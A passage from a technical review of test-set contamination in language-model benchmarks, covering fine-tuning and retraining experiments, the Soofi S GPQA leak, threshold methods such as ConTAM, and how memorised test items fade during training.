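Spiesberger and colleagues next fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of each benchmark and tested it on both halves. The duplicates were either exact copies or reworded versions, with step-by-step solutions written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The table gives accuracy in percent. Where they tried several kinds of rewording, it shows results for the one that gave the highest accuracy on the duplicated half.

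| Benchmark | Before | Exact copies: duplicated half | Exact copies: other half | Reworded: duplicated half | Reworded: other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 87.5 | 87.9 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 39.2 | 36.2 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 |

On MuSR, the model improved by more than 20 points on both halves, so even with exact copies and a perfect search, the dirty items would score only 0.6 points higher than the clean ones. Llama 2's test would detect no effect, even though the overall score had risen by a third.

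Some of this rise probably comes from imitating how a stronger model reasons about such problems, since solutions from a better teacher model raised the scores further. But fine-tuning on the training examples most similar to MuSR items, none of which were duplicates, changed the score by less than 3 points, so related text alone was not enough to produce the rise.

The effects on the other benchmarks were smaller or less certain. Reworded ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and the most heavily altered version lowered accuracy to 28 percent. Olmo 3 had been trained on about half of these puzzles before the experiment. On MBPP, exact copies helped mainly with the copied items, which is consistent with memorisation. Reworded versions raised the score on the other half by 7.2 points, but this is only about 1.5 standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent.

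To estimate the effect of a realistic amount of contamination, Spiesberger and colleagues first calculated how often duplicates occur naturally. Among the 0.1 percent of training examples closest to an MBPP item, about 40 percent were duplicates of it, or about 4 in every 10,000 training examples. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 and two Qwen models from Alibaba on 10,000 ordinary examples, then repeated the training with 500 replaced by reworded MuSR items, four for each of 125 test items.

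After ten passes through the data, models trained with the duplicates scored 13 to 17 points higher on the duplicated items than models trained without them, and 10 to 11 points higher on the remaining 125 items. The Olmo 3 result is the least certain, because there was no difference on the remaining items after five passes and part of the later gap came from the uncontaminated model getting worse.

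The experiment's contamination rate is also less realistic than it sounds. MuSR has no known duplicates in the Olmo 3 data, so the researchers used the rate for MBPP, whose simple exercises are unusually common. As a result, 5 percent of the fine-tuning data came from a single benchmark. The experiment shows that a few reworded copies per item can raise scores on the whole benchmark, but it doesn't show that this has happened with any published model.

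### Reworded GPQA questions in Soofi S

In July 2026, a German research consortium disclosed that it had accidentally trained a model on reworded test questions. The model, Soofi S, has about 30 billion parameters and specialises in German and English. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the last part of its main training included a dataset called QA-base. This dataset was supposed to contain reworded questions from the training splits of 25 benchmarks, but it also contained reworded test questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, in English and in machine-translated German.

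GPQA has no training split, and its publishers put all the test questions online in a single file group labelled "train". The consortium's program selected data by this misleading label, so it included the test questions. People outside the project noticed them in the published dataset soon after the model's release. A full review then found the same mistake for three other benchmarks, none of which the consortium had used to evaluate the model.

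The developers had tracked benchmark scores throughout this stage of training and noticed nothing unusual. The score on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4 percent, while the model gained 18.3 points on HumanEval and 9.0 on the science and mathematics part of MMLU. All of QA-base made up only about 0.05 percent of the data for this stage, so scores did not jump when the contaminated questions entered training.

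The developers did not report a comparable training run without the leaked questions, so it is unknown how much of the 11-point rise came from the leak. This matters because the original results put Soofi S 9.6 points ahead of an Nvidia model with the same architecture on GPQA-Diamond, according to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026). The consortium has withdrawn its GPQA scores and recalculated the averages for all the models it compared, and it says the rankings did not change. A consortium partner also confirmed the general results with test data it had kept private.

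Droste and colleagues now check every dataset against a list of permitted splits, which addresses the cause of the leak. They also screen the final training data for n-gram overlap with their benchmarks. This screen alone could easily miss another leak of this kind, because the GPQA questions were reworded and partly translated.

### When related text teaches a real skill

Not everyone would call all of this contamination. One MBPP item asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and one HumanEval problem asks for the sum of the numbers from 1 to n. Any large collection of code will contain many solutions to standard exercises like these. A student who had practised on similar exercises would not be cheating in an exam. Under Spiesberger and colleagues' definition, however, a training example can count as a duplicate if it merely supplies the idea needed to solve the test problem, and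 a passage from a good textbook might do that.

Yang and colleagues don't settle when training on a similar problem counts as contamination. They worry that a model trained on the question about Diane's age may learn a fixed solution to the one about Emil's without understanding such problems in general. But GSM8K's publishers released the training split for developers to train models on this kind of problem.

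Whether the training was unfair therefore depends partly on what people conclude from the score. If a developer claims only that a model can write short Python functions, practice on similar functions makes the claim more likely to be true. But presenting the same score as evidence of general reasoning is misleading if the improvement does not extend to other types of task. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that developers may reasonably want to train models on every common task, but argue that developers who do this should say so, because readers usually assume that a test measures performance on new problems.

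Other benchmarks can help to separate the two cases. After training on reworded MBPP items, Olmo 3's score on HumanEval rose from 55.3 to 67.0 percent, which suggests that it had become better at programming. The MuSR training did not improve its score on TrueDetective, a set of detective stories. Spiesberger and colleagues interpret the MuSR gains as shallow generalisation, meaning that they extend to new items of the same benchmark but not to related ones. However, Olmo 3 scored close to chance on TrueDetective before and after the training, so the test may have been too hard to show improvement. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting a related benchmark on which the model already scores well above chance.

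The usual distinction between training and test splits is not enough to define contamination either. Droste and colleagues treated reworded training questions as legitimate and reworded test questions as contamination. Yet in the MuSR experiment, training on exact copies of test items helped the model no more with those items than with others from the same benchmark. Training questions of the same type might have raised the score just as much without counting as contamination.

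## Choosing the threshold from measured score gains

Llama 2 uses cut-offs of 20 and 80 percent for every benchmark, regardless of how the overlap affects scores. Singh and colleagues propose choosing the threshold from the scores instead. They reason that a useful overlap rule should flag the items on which the training data gave the model an unfair advantage. If a model does no better on the flagged items, either the rule has flagged the wrong ones or the overlap makes no difference to the benchmark result.

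### Estimated performance gain and its z-score

For each rule and threshold, they calculate

estimated performance gain = score on the whole benchmark − score on the items judged uncontaminated

This is the same quantity as the inflation estimated earlier for Llama 2. It equals f × (F − U), the share of items that are flagged times how much higher the model scores on them than on unflagged items, so two flagged items hardly change it, however well the model does on them.

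An item counts as contaminated if its contamination percentage is above the threshold. At a threshold of 0 percent any match is enough, and at 100 percent the rule flags nothing. If only a few clean items remain, the gain can be large by luck. Singh and colleagues therefore divide it by the standard error of the clean items' score:

z = estimated performance gain / (σ/√N)

Here N is the number of clean items and σ is the standard deviation of the scores on the whole benchmark. The threshold with the highest z is chosen.

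Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. It correctly answers 90 of the 100 questions with more than 50 percent overlap, 160 of the 200 with 10 to 50 percent, 150 of the 300 with some overlap but less than 10 percent, and 200 of the 400 with none.

| Threshold | Flagged questions | Score on clean questions | Estimated performance gain | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
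| 50% | 100 | 56.7% | 3.3 points | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 300 | 50.0% | 10.0 points | 1.9 | 5.4 |
| 0% | 600 | 50.0% | 10.0 points | 2.4 | 4.1 |

The 50 percent threshold misses two thirds of the gain. The 10 and 0 percent thresholds give the same gain, but the 0 percent threshold flags 300 more questions, on which the model does no better than on the clean ones. The z-score is higher at 10 percent because more clean questions remain. When two thresholds give the same gain, the method therefore selects the one that flags fewer questions.

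### Reading the plot

Singh and colleagues also plot the gain against the share of the benchmark that the rule flags. They call this a ConTAM plot, after their Contamination Threshold Analysis Method. Lowering the threshold moves a point to the right. In the example, the gain rises from 3.3 points at 10 percent flagged to 10 points at 30 percent, then stays level until the line ends at 60 percent.

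The line rises when newly flagged items score above the average of the items that are still clean and falls when they score below it. A steep rise suggests the rule is finding contaminated items with few false positives. In mathematical word problems, the line often falls towards the right-hand end because fragments such as "a mosaic with chips of" match unrelated text.

Each rule's line ends at the share of items in which the rule finds any match. If one line stops at 30 percent and another is still rising at 60, the rule with the shorter line has probably missed contaminated items. The plot depends only on how each rule ranks the items, so it can compare rules whose percentages are on different scales.

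### Four ways to score the same overlap

Singh and colleagues compared four scores. The table applies them to a 40-token item that shares a run of 12 tokens with one training document and a separate run of eight with another. The minimum match length is eight tokens.

| Score | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| n-gram share (from PaLM) | Share of the item's 8-grams found in the training data | 6 of 33, or 18% |
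| Token share (based on GPT-3) | Share of tokens that lie in any shared 8-gram | 20 of 40, or 50% |
| Llama 2 rule | Share of tokens in any matched run, with a skipgram budget | 20 of 40, or 50% |
| Longest match | Share of tokens in the longest matched run | 12 of 40, or 30% |

The paper proposes longest match, which ignores the eight-token run so that fragments from other documents don't count. Longest match and the Llama 2 rule keep capitals and punctuation, while the n-gram and token shares ignore them.

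They tested these scores on 13 benchmarks and seven models, giving 91 pairs. The models were four versions of Llama 1, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and three Pythia models, with 1.4 to 12 billion. The Pythia models were trained on the Pile, an openly available text collection, and the Llama models on Meta's own corpus. The researchers varied the minimum match length from 8 to 20 tokens and the skipgram budget from 0 to 5. For the n-gram and token shares, they also varied the number of times a match had to occur in the training data, from 1 to 100.

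### Where longest match finds more

The table counts the models for which each score found a significant gain, out of seven per benchmark.

| Benchmark | n-gram share | Token share | Llama 2 rule | Longest match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| HellaSwag | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| PIQA | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 6 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Natural Questions (Google queries) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
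| HumanEval | 5 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| MMLU | 3 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| GSM8K | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| MBPP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| MATH | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| COPA, SIQA and DM Contest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 37 | 36 | 33 | 54 |

Longest match found a gain in 54 pairs and the Llama 2 rule in 33. All 21 additional pairs come from five benchmarks that test mathematics, programming and academic knowledge. On the other benchmarks, the two scores found gains in the same number of pairs.

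Singh and colleagues computed every score in this comparison with a minimum of eight tokens and a skipgram budget of zero, the settings they had found to work best. Llama 2 originally used a minimum of ten tokens and a budget of four, so the comparison does not test its original settings. With a budget of zero, the Llama 2 rule differs from the token share only in keeping capitals and punctuation, which explains why their totals are similar.

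The totals also overstate the evidence. The four Llama models share one corpus and the same flagged items, so a group of unusually easy items could produce all four significant results. A pair can also fall on either side of the significance cutoff by chance. Under longest match, the 7B model showed a gain on MATH and the 13B model showed none, although their plots look much alike.

Measured gains of zero also need careful interpretation. In DM Contest, a set of programming problems, none of the overlap scores flagged any items. In COPA and SIQA, which test commonsense reasoning, the searches flagged up to about half the items, but there was no measurable gain. COPA has only 100 items, though. If a model gets 80 percent of them right and half are flagged, the gain has to exceed 11 points to reach a z of 2.

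### Thresholds, match length and frequency

The best thresholds were between 4 and 40 percent, and 41 of the 55 reported values were below 20 percent. Llama 2's dirty group, which starts at 80 percent, would leave out most of the items that contributed to these gains. However, the percentages are not directly comparable, because longest match gives lower values than a score that adds up all the matches. On HellaSwag, the Llama 2 rule worked best for the Llama 1 models, and its best thresholds were only slightly above Llama 2's limit for clean items.

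A low threshold can have the same effect as flagging every question that contains a match. On MMLU, the best threshold for the 65B model was 8 percent. A single eight-token match exceeds this in any question shorter than 100 tokens, so the threshold makes a difference only for longer questions.

Thresholds varied much less between models on the same benchmark (a standard deviation of 2 percentage points) than between benchmarks (10 points). Singh and colleagues therefore recommend setting a separate threshold for each benchmark at a minimum, and reporting it with the share of flagged items and the score gain.

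Minimum match lengths above eight tokens missed contaminated items on almost every benchmark. On PIQA, 67.9 percent of items shared an 8-gram with Llama 1's training data, but only 33.8 percent shared a 10-gram. The largest gain for the 65B model was about 4 points with 10-grams or longer, and clearly higher with 8-grams. Eight was the shortest length tested, so the experiment does not show whether six or seven would work better. It also uses the score gain to distinguish missed contamination from harmless shared phrases. If everyday phrases are more common in easy PIQA items, matching on 8-grams would raise the gain even without memorisation.

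The skipgram budget made almost no difference to the score gain. Singh and colleagues ranked each benchmark's items by overlap with a budget of five and again with none, and the rank correlations were between 0.978 and 0.997, where 1 means an identical order. An item's overlap percentage could still change by up to 54 points on MATH. These changes hardly matter when the threshold is fitted to the scores, but with fixed cut-offs of 20 and 80 percent, the budget could move an item from clean to not clean, or from not dirty to dirty.

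Requiring a match to occur at least five times in the corpus removed items that contributed to the gain, and higher minimums removed more. The researchers had expected text that occurs only once in a huge corpus to be of little use to a model, but even a single match can identify an item on which a model does unusually well. The single occurrence may not be the cause, because the model may also have seen reworded copies that the search did not count.

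### How large the gains were

In eight of the 13 benchmarks, more than half the items were flagged for the Llama 1 corpus. For the 65B model, the estimated gain was 25 points on BIG-Bench Hard, 18 on HumanEval, and at least 10 on each of HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA. The Pythia models' estimated gains were mostly between 2 and 8 points.

These effects are much larger than developers usually report. Llama 2's developers found no effect on BIG-Bench Hard or HumanEval, and a gain of only about 1 point on MMLU for their 70B model. Singh and colleagues conclude that many developers have underestimated contamination in their model releases because their rules missed contaminated items or flagged too many harmless ones. The models and corpora also differ, though, so the rules may not explain the whole difference. The HumanEval figure is imprecise too, because the benchmark is small and the average z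 for longest match was only 2.6.

On about half the benchmarks, larger models gained more from the same amount of overlap. On GSM8K, larger models also benefited from items that looked like false positives for smaller models, so the best threshold for the larger models was lower. On TriviaQA, HellaSwag, COPA and PIQA, the larger Llama models gained less than the smaller ones. Singh and colleagues suggest that the larger models already did so well on these benchmarks that memorisation could add little.

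### What Llama 3's developers reported

Meta adopted a version of this method for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* measures overlap as the share of an example's tokens that are part of any 8-gram also found in the training data, rather than by longest match. For each benchmark, the developers use one threshold for all three model sizes (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters), choosing the one with the largest significant gain across them. The table gives the gains in points for about half of their benchmarks.

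| Benchmark | Flagged items | Gain, 8B | Gain, 70B | Gain, 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC | 99% | 2.4 | 11.0 | 6.4 |
| AGIEval (human exams) | 98% | 8.5 | 19.9 | 16.3 |
| BoolQ | 96% | 4.0 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 95% | 26.0 | 36.0 | 41.0 |
| HellaSwag | 85% | 14.8 | 14.8 | 14.3 |
| WorldSense | 73% | −3.1 | −0.4 | 3.9 |
| PIQA | 55% | 8.5 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| Natural Questions | 52% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
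| GSM8K | 41% | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| MATH | 1% | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| SQuAD | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The percentages for SQuAD and MATH are low because no threshold produced a gain, so the thresholds selected were ones that flag almost nothing. Lower thresholds flagged many items in both benchmarks, so the low percentages don't show that the training data were free of them. The developers suggest that either the overlap didn't help or longer n-grams would give a better estimate. SQuAD probably showed no gain because its passages come from Wikipedia and the prompt supplies them anyway. For MATH, the choice of overlap score may matter, since token share had shown no gain for any of the seven older models, while longest match had shown one for three.

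Six of the 21 benchmarks have no figures, including MMLU and HumanEval, two of the most widely quoted. The developers explain that 8-gram overlap was so high on four of the six, even with higher thresholds, that they could not get a good estimate. Longest match might have done better here too, since it had revealed gains on MMLU and HumanEval for all seven older models.

The largest gains in the table, on BIG-Bench Hard, are also the least plausible. The 405B model scored 85.9 percent overall, so a gain of 41.0 points implies a score of about 45 percent on the clean items. The 70B model scored 81.6 percent overall and about 46 percent on the clean items. If memorisation explained these gains, the 405B model should still do better than the 70B model on questions that neither had seen. The benchmark combines 23 tasks, and the clean 5 percent of items is roughly the size of one task. The clean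 items may come mainly from one or two unusually hard tasks, in which case the comparison measures the difficulty of those tasks more than contamination.

The same problem affects QuAC, where about 1 percent of the items remain. Removing the flagged items raised GPT-3's score on this benchmark but lowered the scores of all three Llama 3 models.

The z-score gives no signal when a rule flags almost everything or almost nothing, and it becomes less reliable as the clean group shrinks. If a share f of the items is flagged at random, z has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about √f, which is 0.3 when a tenth of the benchmark is flagged and 0.95 when nine tenths is. A z of 2 is therefore much more likely to arise by chance when most items are flagged, and trying many thresholds makes such a chance result more likely still.

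### Easy items also produce a gain

In the example with 1,000 questions, the estimated gain would still be 10 points if the flagged questions were easier and the model had memorised none of them. Choosing the threshold with the highest z makes this problem worse, because it favours groupings that separate high-scoring questions from low-scoring ones, whatever the reason for the difference.

*Excess Separability* calls such a comparison circular if the contamination score is correlated with difficulty. It argues that this is likely because easy items are shorter, more formulaic and more likely to recur online, and because a match of the same length covers a larger percentage of a short item. *BenchMarker* found that, after adjusting for the models' abilities, contaminated multiple-choice questions were easier than others and less good at separating strong models from weak ones. This could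 mean that easy questions are more likely to be contaminated, or that contaminated questions look easy because many models have memorised them.

Singh and colleagues concede that searching through many arbitrary rules could turn up one that simply picks out easy items. They therefore recommend comparing only rules that are likely to capture contamination. They also think a rule that only finds easy items is unlikely to do well across many benchmarks. In their results, the best method was consistent across model families and sizes.

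This supports longest match as a rule more than it supports the estimated gains. Familiar topics are probably easier than obscure ones in most benchmarks, so even when a rule works on all of them, part of the gain can come from easier items. Choosing the threshold and measuring the gain on the same items also biases the estimate upwards. *Excess Separability* avoids a similar bias in its own method by measuring accuracy on items not used to fit the score. Researchers could similarly choose the threshold on half of a benchmark and measure the gain on the other half.

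### A test with known contamination

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, tested the threshold rule on models whose true scores they knew. They used pairs of 8-billion-parameter models that had the same training, except that one model in each pair was also trained on test items, with up to 256 copies of each item. The model trained without these items shows what the contaminated model would have scored without them. They then simulated test sets of 500 items, 30 percent of them contaminated.

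They applied the rule to a membership-inference score, which uses a model's token probabilities to estimate whether a text was in its training data, rather than to n-gram overlap. In most settings, the threshold with the highest z flagged about 60 percent of the items, twice the share that was actually in the training data.

The table gives the typical error in points before and after removing the items flagged by the threshold rule. In the first three columns of results, the contaminated items are a random selection. In the last three, they are all easy, medium or hard items with 64 or 256 copies each.

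| Benchmark and method | 1 copy | 16 copies | 64 or 256 copies | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, uncorrected | 1.8 | 6.4 | 13.1 | 0.5 | 10.3 | 29.2 |
| MMLU, threshold rule | 7.4 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 14.8 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| PIQA, uncorrected | 0.9 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.9 |
| PIQA, threshold rule | 9.5 | 7.7 | 6.5 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 |
| HellaSwag, uncorrected | 0.9 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 16.7 |
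| HellaSwag, threshold rule | 10.0 | 7.8 | 8.0 | 13.3 | 12.9 | 5.2 |

The rule reduced the error on MMLU from 13.1 to 2.1 points when contamination was heavy and random. On PIQA and HellaSwag, it made the estimate worse in every case except the one with hard items.

The results for easy items confirm the objection about difficulty. The model would have answered nearly all of these items correctly without contamination, so contamination hardly changed its MMLU score. Removing the flagged items left a harder test, and the corrected score was wrong by 14.8 points. Even a perfect search for contaminated items would not prevent this error, because the remaining items would no longer represent the full benchmark.

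The n-gram version may do better than these figures suggest. The membership-inference score covers the answer as well as the question, and a model that gets a question right usually assigns the correct answer a high probability. Correctly answered items therefore tend to look contaminated even if the model has never seen them. N-gram overlap does not use the model's probabilities, so a correct answer does not directly affect it, although overlap can still be related to difficulty.

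Wei and colleagues propose that developers add a few randomly chosen test items to the training data, then use them to calibrate an estimate of which other items the model has memorised. They combine this with a second model's estimate of whether the first model would have answered each item correctly without contamination. On MMLU, the combined method had an error of 1.8 points under heavy random contamination, but 11.2 points when the contaminated items were easy.

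### Other uses and alternatives in 2026

Some later work reports a performance gain without measuring it. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and flagged 13.8 percent. They report an "estimated performance gain" of 5.4 points for science and technology, but calculate it as accuracy × share of flagged questions × 0.4. The real gain is the share of flagged questions multiplied by the difference in accuracy between flagged and unflagged questions, so their formula assumes that models score about 30 points higher on flagged questions. It gives a positive gain if any question is flagged, even if the models do worse on flagged questions.

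Human judgement is another way to set a threshold. For *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026), a study of automated fact-checking, two annotators labelled 180 claims as contaminated or uncontaminated. The researchers chose the similarity threshold that agreed best with these labels, and the better of two embedding models matched the labels 82.2 percent of the time. This method doesn't use scores, so it cannot favour easy items in the same way. But the labels reflect what people regard as contamination, which may differ from what helps a model.

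*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* uses no threshold and instead compares each model's accuracy on the original and reworded versions of the same items. Models fine-tuned on test items scored 18.7 points higher on the original wording, after correction for a clean model's result. For models fine-tuned only on the training split, the difference was −1.2 points. The correction is needed because rewording can itself make an item harder. On HellaSwag, even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the reworded items.

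Singh and colleagues accept that their evidence is correlational. A direct test would be to remove the flagged text, retrain the model and check whether its score falls. They consider this too expensive for routine use, and expect small models to be a poor substitute because the effect changes with size. The translation experiments by Kocyigit and colleagues support this concern, since contamination inflated scores 2.5 times as much in an 8-billion-parameter model as in a 1-billion-parameter one. Singh and colleagues' results also apply only to models straight after pretraining. Further training can widen the gap between a contaminated and a clean model, according to *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026).

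## Training with and without the overlapping text

Clean and dirty items are different questions, so comparing their scores cannot separate contamination from difficulty. Retraining can, because researchers can then compare scores on the same questions with and without the overlapping text in the training data. Suppose a model scores F on the flagged items and U on the rest, and would have scored F₀ on the flagged items without the overlapping text. Then

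F − U = (F − F₀) + (F₀ − U)

The gap between a model's scores on the dirty items and on the others combines the effect of contamination with the difference in difficulty. On HellaSwag, the 70B Llama 2 model scored 92.2 percent on the dirty items and 81.6 percent on the others, a gap of 10.6 points. If the same model trained without the overlapping text had scored 88 percent on the dirty items, contamination would account for 4.2 points of the gap and difficulty for 6.4. Touvron and colleagues report no such model, so the actual split is unknown.

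Researchers can estimate the first term in two ways. They can measure the effect of existing contamination by deleting the overlap from an ordinary dataset and retraining, or the effect of a known amount by adding test items to the training data. If they choose the added items at random, the added and omitted items are equally difficult on average, so researchers can compare a single model's results on the two groups.

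### Deleting the overlap

*DataComp-LM* searched DCLM-baseline for pages that contained an MMLU or HellaSwag question together with at least one of its answer options. It deleted the matching questions and options but kept the rest of each page. For MMLU, it searched only for the last sentence of each question so that formatting differences would hide fewer matches, but this produced many false positives. It then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 276 billion tokens of the remaining text.

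| Benchmark | Original data | Overlap deleted |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.8% | 52.7% |
| HellaSwag | 77.9% | 78.4% |

Neither score fell, and the small increases are probably noise. The number of questions alone gives each score a standard error of about 0.4 points. Two training runs can also differ by chance, and the developers say they could not explore this variation sufficiently. The experiment makes it unlikely that the overlap inflated scores by several points, but it could easily miss an inflation of half a point.

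The model was also trained on only 276 billion of the 3.8 trillion tokens in DCLM-baseline, or about 7 percent. A question with ten copies in the full dataset would on average have less than one copy in a random sample of this size. A search of the full dataset can therefore flag many questions that this model was not trained on.

*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* uses retraining to check a method that selects training documents whose word frequencies resemble those of seven target benchmarks. The method might simply have been selecting leaked test items, so the researchers removed every document that shared a 13-gram with any of 12 benchmarks, repeated the selection, and trained new models with 1.34 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens. They did the same for a random selection and for DSIR, an older selection method. The table gives average accuracy on the seven benchmarks.

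| Selection method | Original data | Overlapping documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 62.39% | 62.17% |
| Random | 58.26% | 58.77% |
| DSIR | 59.42% | 59.88% |

All three changes are about as large as the variation between training runs with different random seeds (standard deviations of 0.26 to 0.56 points). The new method's lead over random selection fell from 4.13 to 3.40 points, a drop that could also be due to chance. Contamination by exact copies therefore cannot explain most of the lead.

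Only 161 of the 36,934 scored test items shared a 13-gram with the training data, and excluding them from the evaluation changed the lead by 0.03 points. The paper also argues that a model cannot have memorised its test items if the training data contain no overlap with them. This holds only for copies that a 13-gram search can find, so it does not cover reworded questions.

### Deleting far too much

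Jiang and colleagues tested the matching rules by deleting every training document that a rule flagged, then training 124-million-parameter models on the rest. They reversed the direction of Llama 2's check by measuring how much of each sentence in a training document also occurred in the benchmark, and they removed the whole document if even one sentence was flagged. The table shows some of the settings they tried.

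| Benchmark | Rule | n | Threshold | Documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | PaLM | 5 | 70% | 0.008% |
| SQuAD | Llama 2 | 6 | 70% | 76.4% |
| SQuAD | Llama 2 | 6 | 80% | 43.1% |
| CNN/Daily Mail | PaLM | 8 | 70% | 0.03% |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Any shared n-gram | 9 | none | 3.5% |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Any shared n-gram | 11 | none | 0.5% |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Llama 2 | 14 | 70% | 14.7% |
| MMLU | Llama 2 | 12 | 80% | 6.8% |
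| MMLU | Llama 2 | 20 | 90% | 1.9% |

Jiang and colleagues trained models without the documents that each rule flagged, except for PaLM's rule, which flagged too few. The other rules removed between 3 and more than 30 percent of the tokens, with no consistent effect on scores. Some models trained without over 30 percent of the data did as well as the original. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the rules often flag documents that are not contaminated.

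Jiang and colleagues may not have applied Llama 2's rule as Touvron and colleagues describe it. A sentence can reach the 70 percent threshold only if it contains a shared 14-gram, and any shared 14-gram contains a shared 11-gram. The Llama 2 rule with n = 14 should therefore flag no more documents than a plain search for 11-grams, but it flagged 14.7 percent of documents while the plain search flagged 0.5 percent. Counting words in one search and tokens in the other is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Jiang and colleagues object that a token can have different meanings in different contexts, which suggests that they marked a token wherever it appeared once it had occurred in any shared run, whereas Touvron and colleagues mark it only inside the run. The experiment is therefore better evidence against deleting whole documents because of a single sentence than against Llama 2's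 percentages.

### Adding test items a known number of times

Experiments that add test items to the training data find much larger effects. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) pooled questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and PIQA. They removed near-duplicate questions, which all seven benchmarks contained, because seeing one could help a model answer another that was meant to be unseen. They then kept 10,000 questions out of the training data and inserted each of the others, with its correct answer, at random positions between 4 and 144 times.

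The next table gives the accuracy, in percent, of models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The 2022 study that introduced the Chinchilla model found this ratio close to optimal for a fixed amount of computation, and researchers often describe longer training as a multiple of it.

| Parameters | Held-out questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
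| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Four copies raised accuracy by 6 points in the smallest model and by more than 15 in the two largest. Bordt and colleagues infer that a single copy could add up to 3 points at this ratio. They did not test single copies, because preliminary runs showed differences of only one or two points, too small to measure reliably.

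Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, did include single copies of test items, in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. They first removed 7,540 documents that already matched the texts they planned to add, then randomly assigned each test item 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies. The added texts, including book passages and biographies for other experiments, made up 0.08 percent of a 100-billion-token training set. In models trained on this set, one copy raised accuracy on HellaSwag, PIQA and the factual-question set PopQA. When the training set had 500 billion tokens and the same additions, scores rose more slowly with the number of copies.

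The gains rarely extended to the items that Wei and colleagues left out of training. Accuracy on these items improved slightly for PopQA and in some HellaSwag settings, but fell for Winogrande. Because items were assigned at random, the results confirm that copying items into the training data can raise the score on those items alone, which is the pattern that comparing clean and dirty items is designed to find.

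Kocyigit and colleagues studied machine translation, where the model must write the answer. They first searched their training data for the test sentences, using 8-grams and a threshold of 70 percent for the longest match, and dropped the roughly 10 percent of test examples they found. They then added 1, 10 or 100 copies of the remaining examples to training runs of 325 billion tokens. To save computing, they started each contaminated run from a checkpoint (a saved intermediate state) of the same uncontaminated model.

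The score rose by at most 9 BLEU points in the 1-billion-parameter model and 30 in the 8-billion-parameter model. Both models trained on the same amount of text, which was about 16 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount for the smaller model and about 2 times for the larger one, so the difference reflects the amount of training per parameter as well as model size.

Contamination had almost no effect in languages that were otherwise absent from the training data. With 100 copies of a Wolof test set in its training data, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 1.8 BLEU when translating into English, compared with 1.5 without them. A model apparently needs other training data in a language before it can benefit from leaked translations.

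Results differ on whether adding more copies keeps raising scores. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, scores on SST-2, MMLU and SQuAD rose up to about 10 copies and then declined, sometimes to below the uncontaminated score at 20 copies. Kocyigit and colleagues saw a similar decline for a few language pairs, but the average gain kept rising. Bordt and colleagues found a steady increase with the number of copies. The decline may occur only in very small models with little training data. When Jiang and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter model with 60 copies of MMLU, its score rose from 22.9 to 23.9 percent, still below the 25 percent expected from guessing, so their MMLU results are weak evidence on whether extra copies help or hurt.

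### How contamination fades during training

A model can forget a test item if it continues to train on other text. Bordt and colleagues added test questions early in the training of a 124-million-parameter model, between one and two times the Chinchilla ratio. The model's advantage on these questions was clear at three times the ratio but had disappeared by seven times, even for questions with 144 copies. This required new text, as part of the advantage remained when the researchers instead repeated the same 100 million tokens.

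They repeated the experiment with OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Starting from an intermediate checkpoint, they added four copies of four benchmarks to the training data, which raised accuracy by an average of 17 points. After 13 percent of the remaining training time, 87 percent of the gain had disappeared. On Winogrande and ARC-Easy, accuracy no longer differed significantly from the uncontaminated model's. On HellaSwag and PIQA, an advantage of about 2 points remained.

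One cause of forgetting is weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at every step. If γ is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay, each step multiplies the parameters by 1 − γλ before adding a new update. What remains of an update from step t₁ at a later step t₂ is the product of these factors:

w = (1 − γλ) × (1 − γλ) × … , with one factor for each step from t₁ + 1 to t₂

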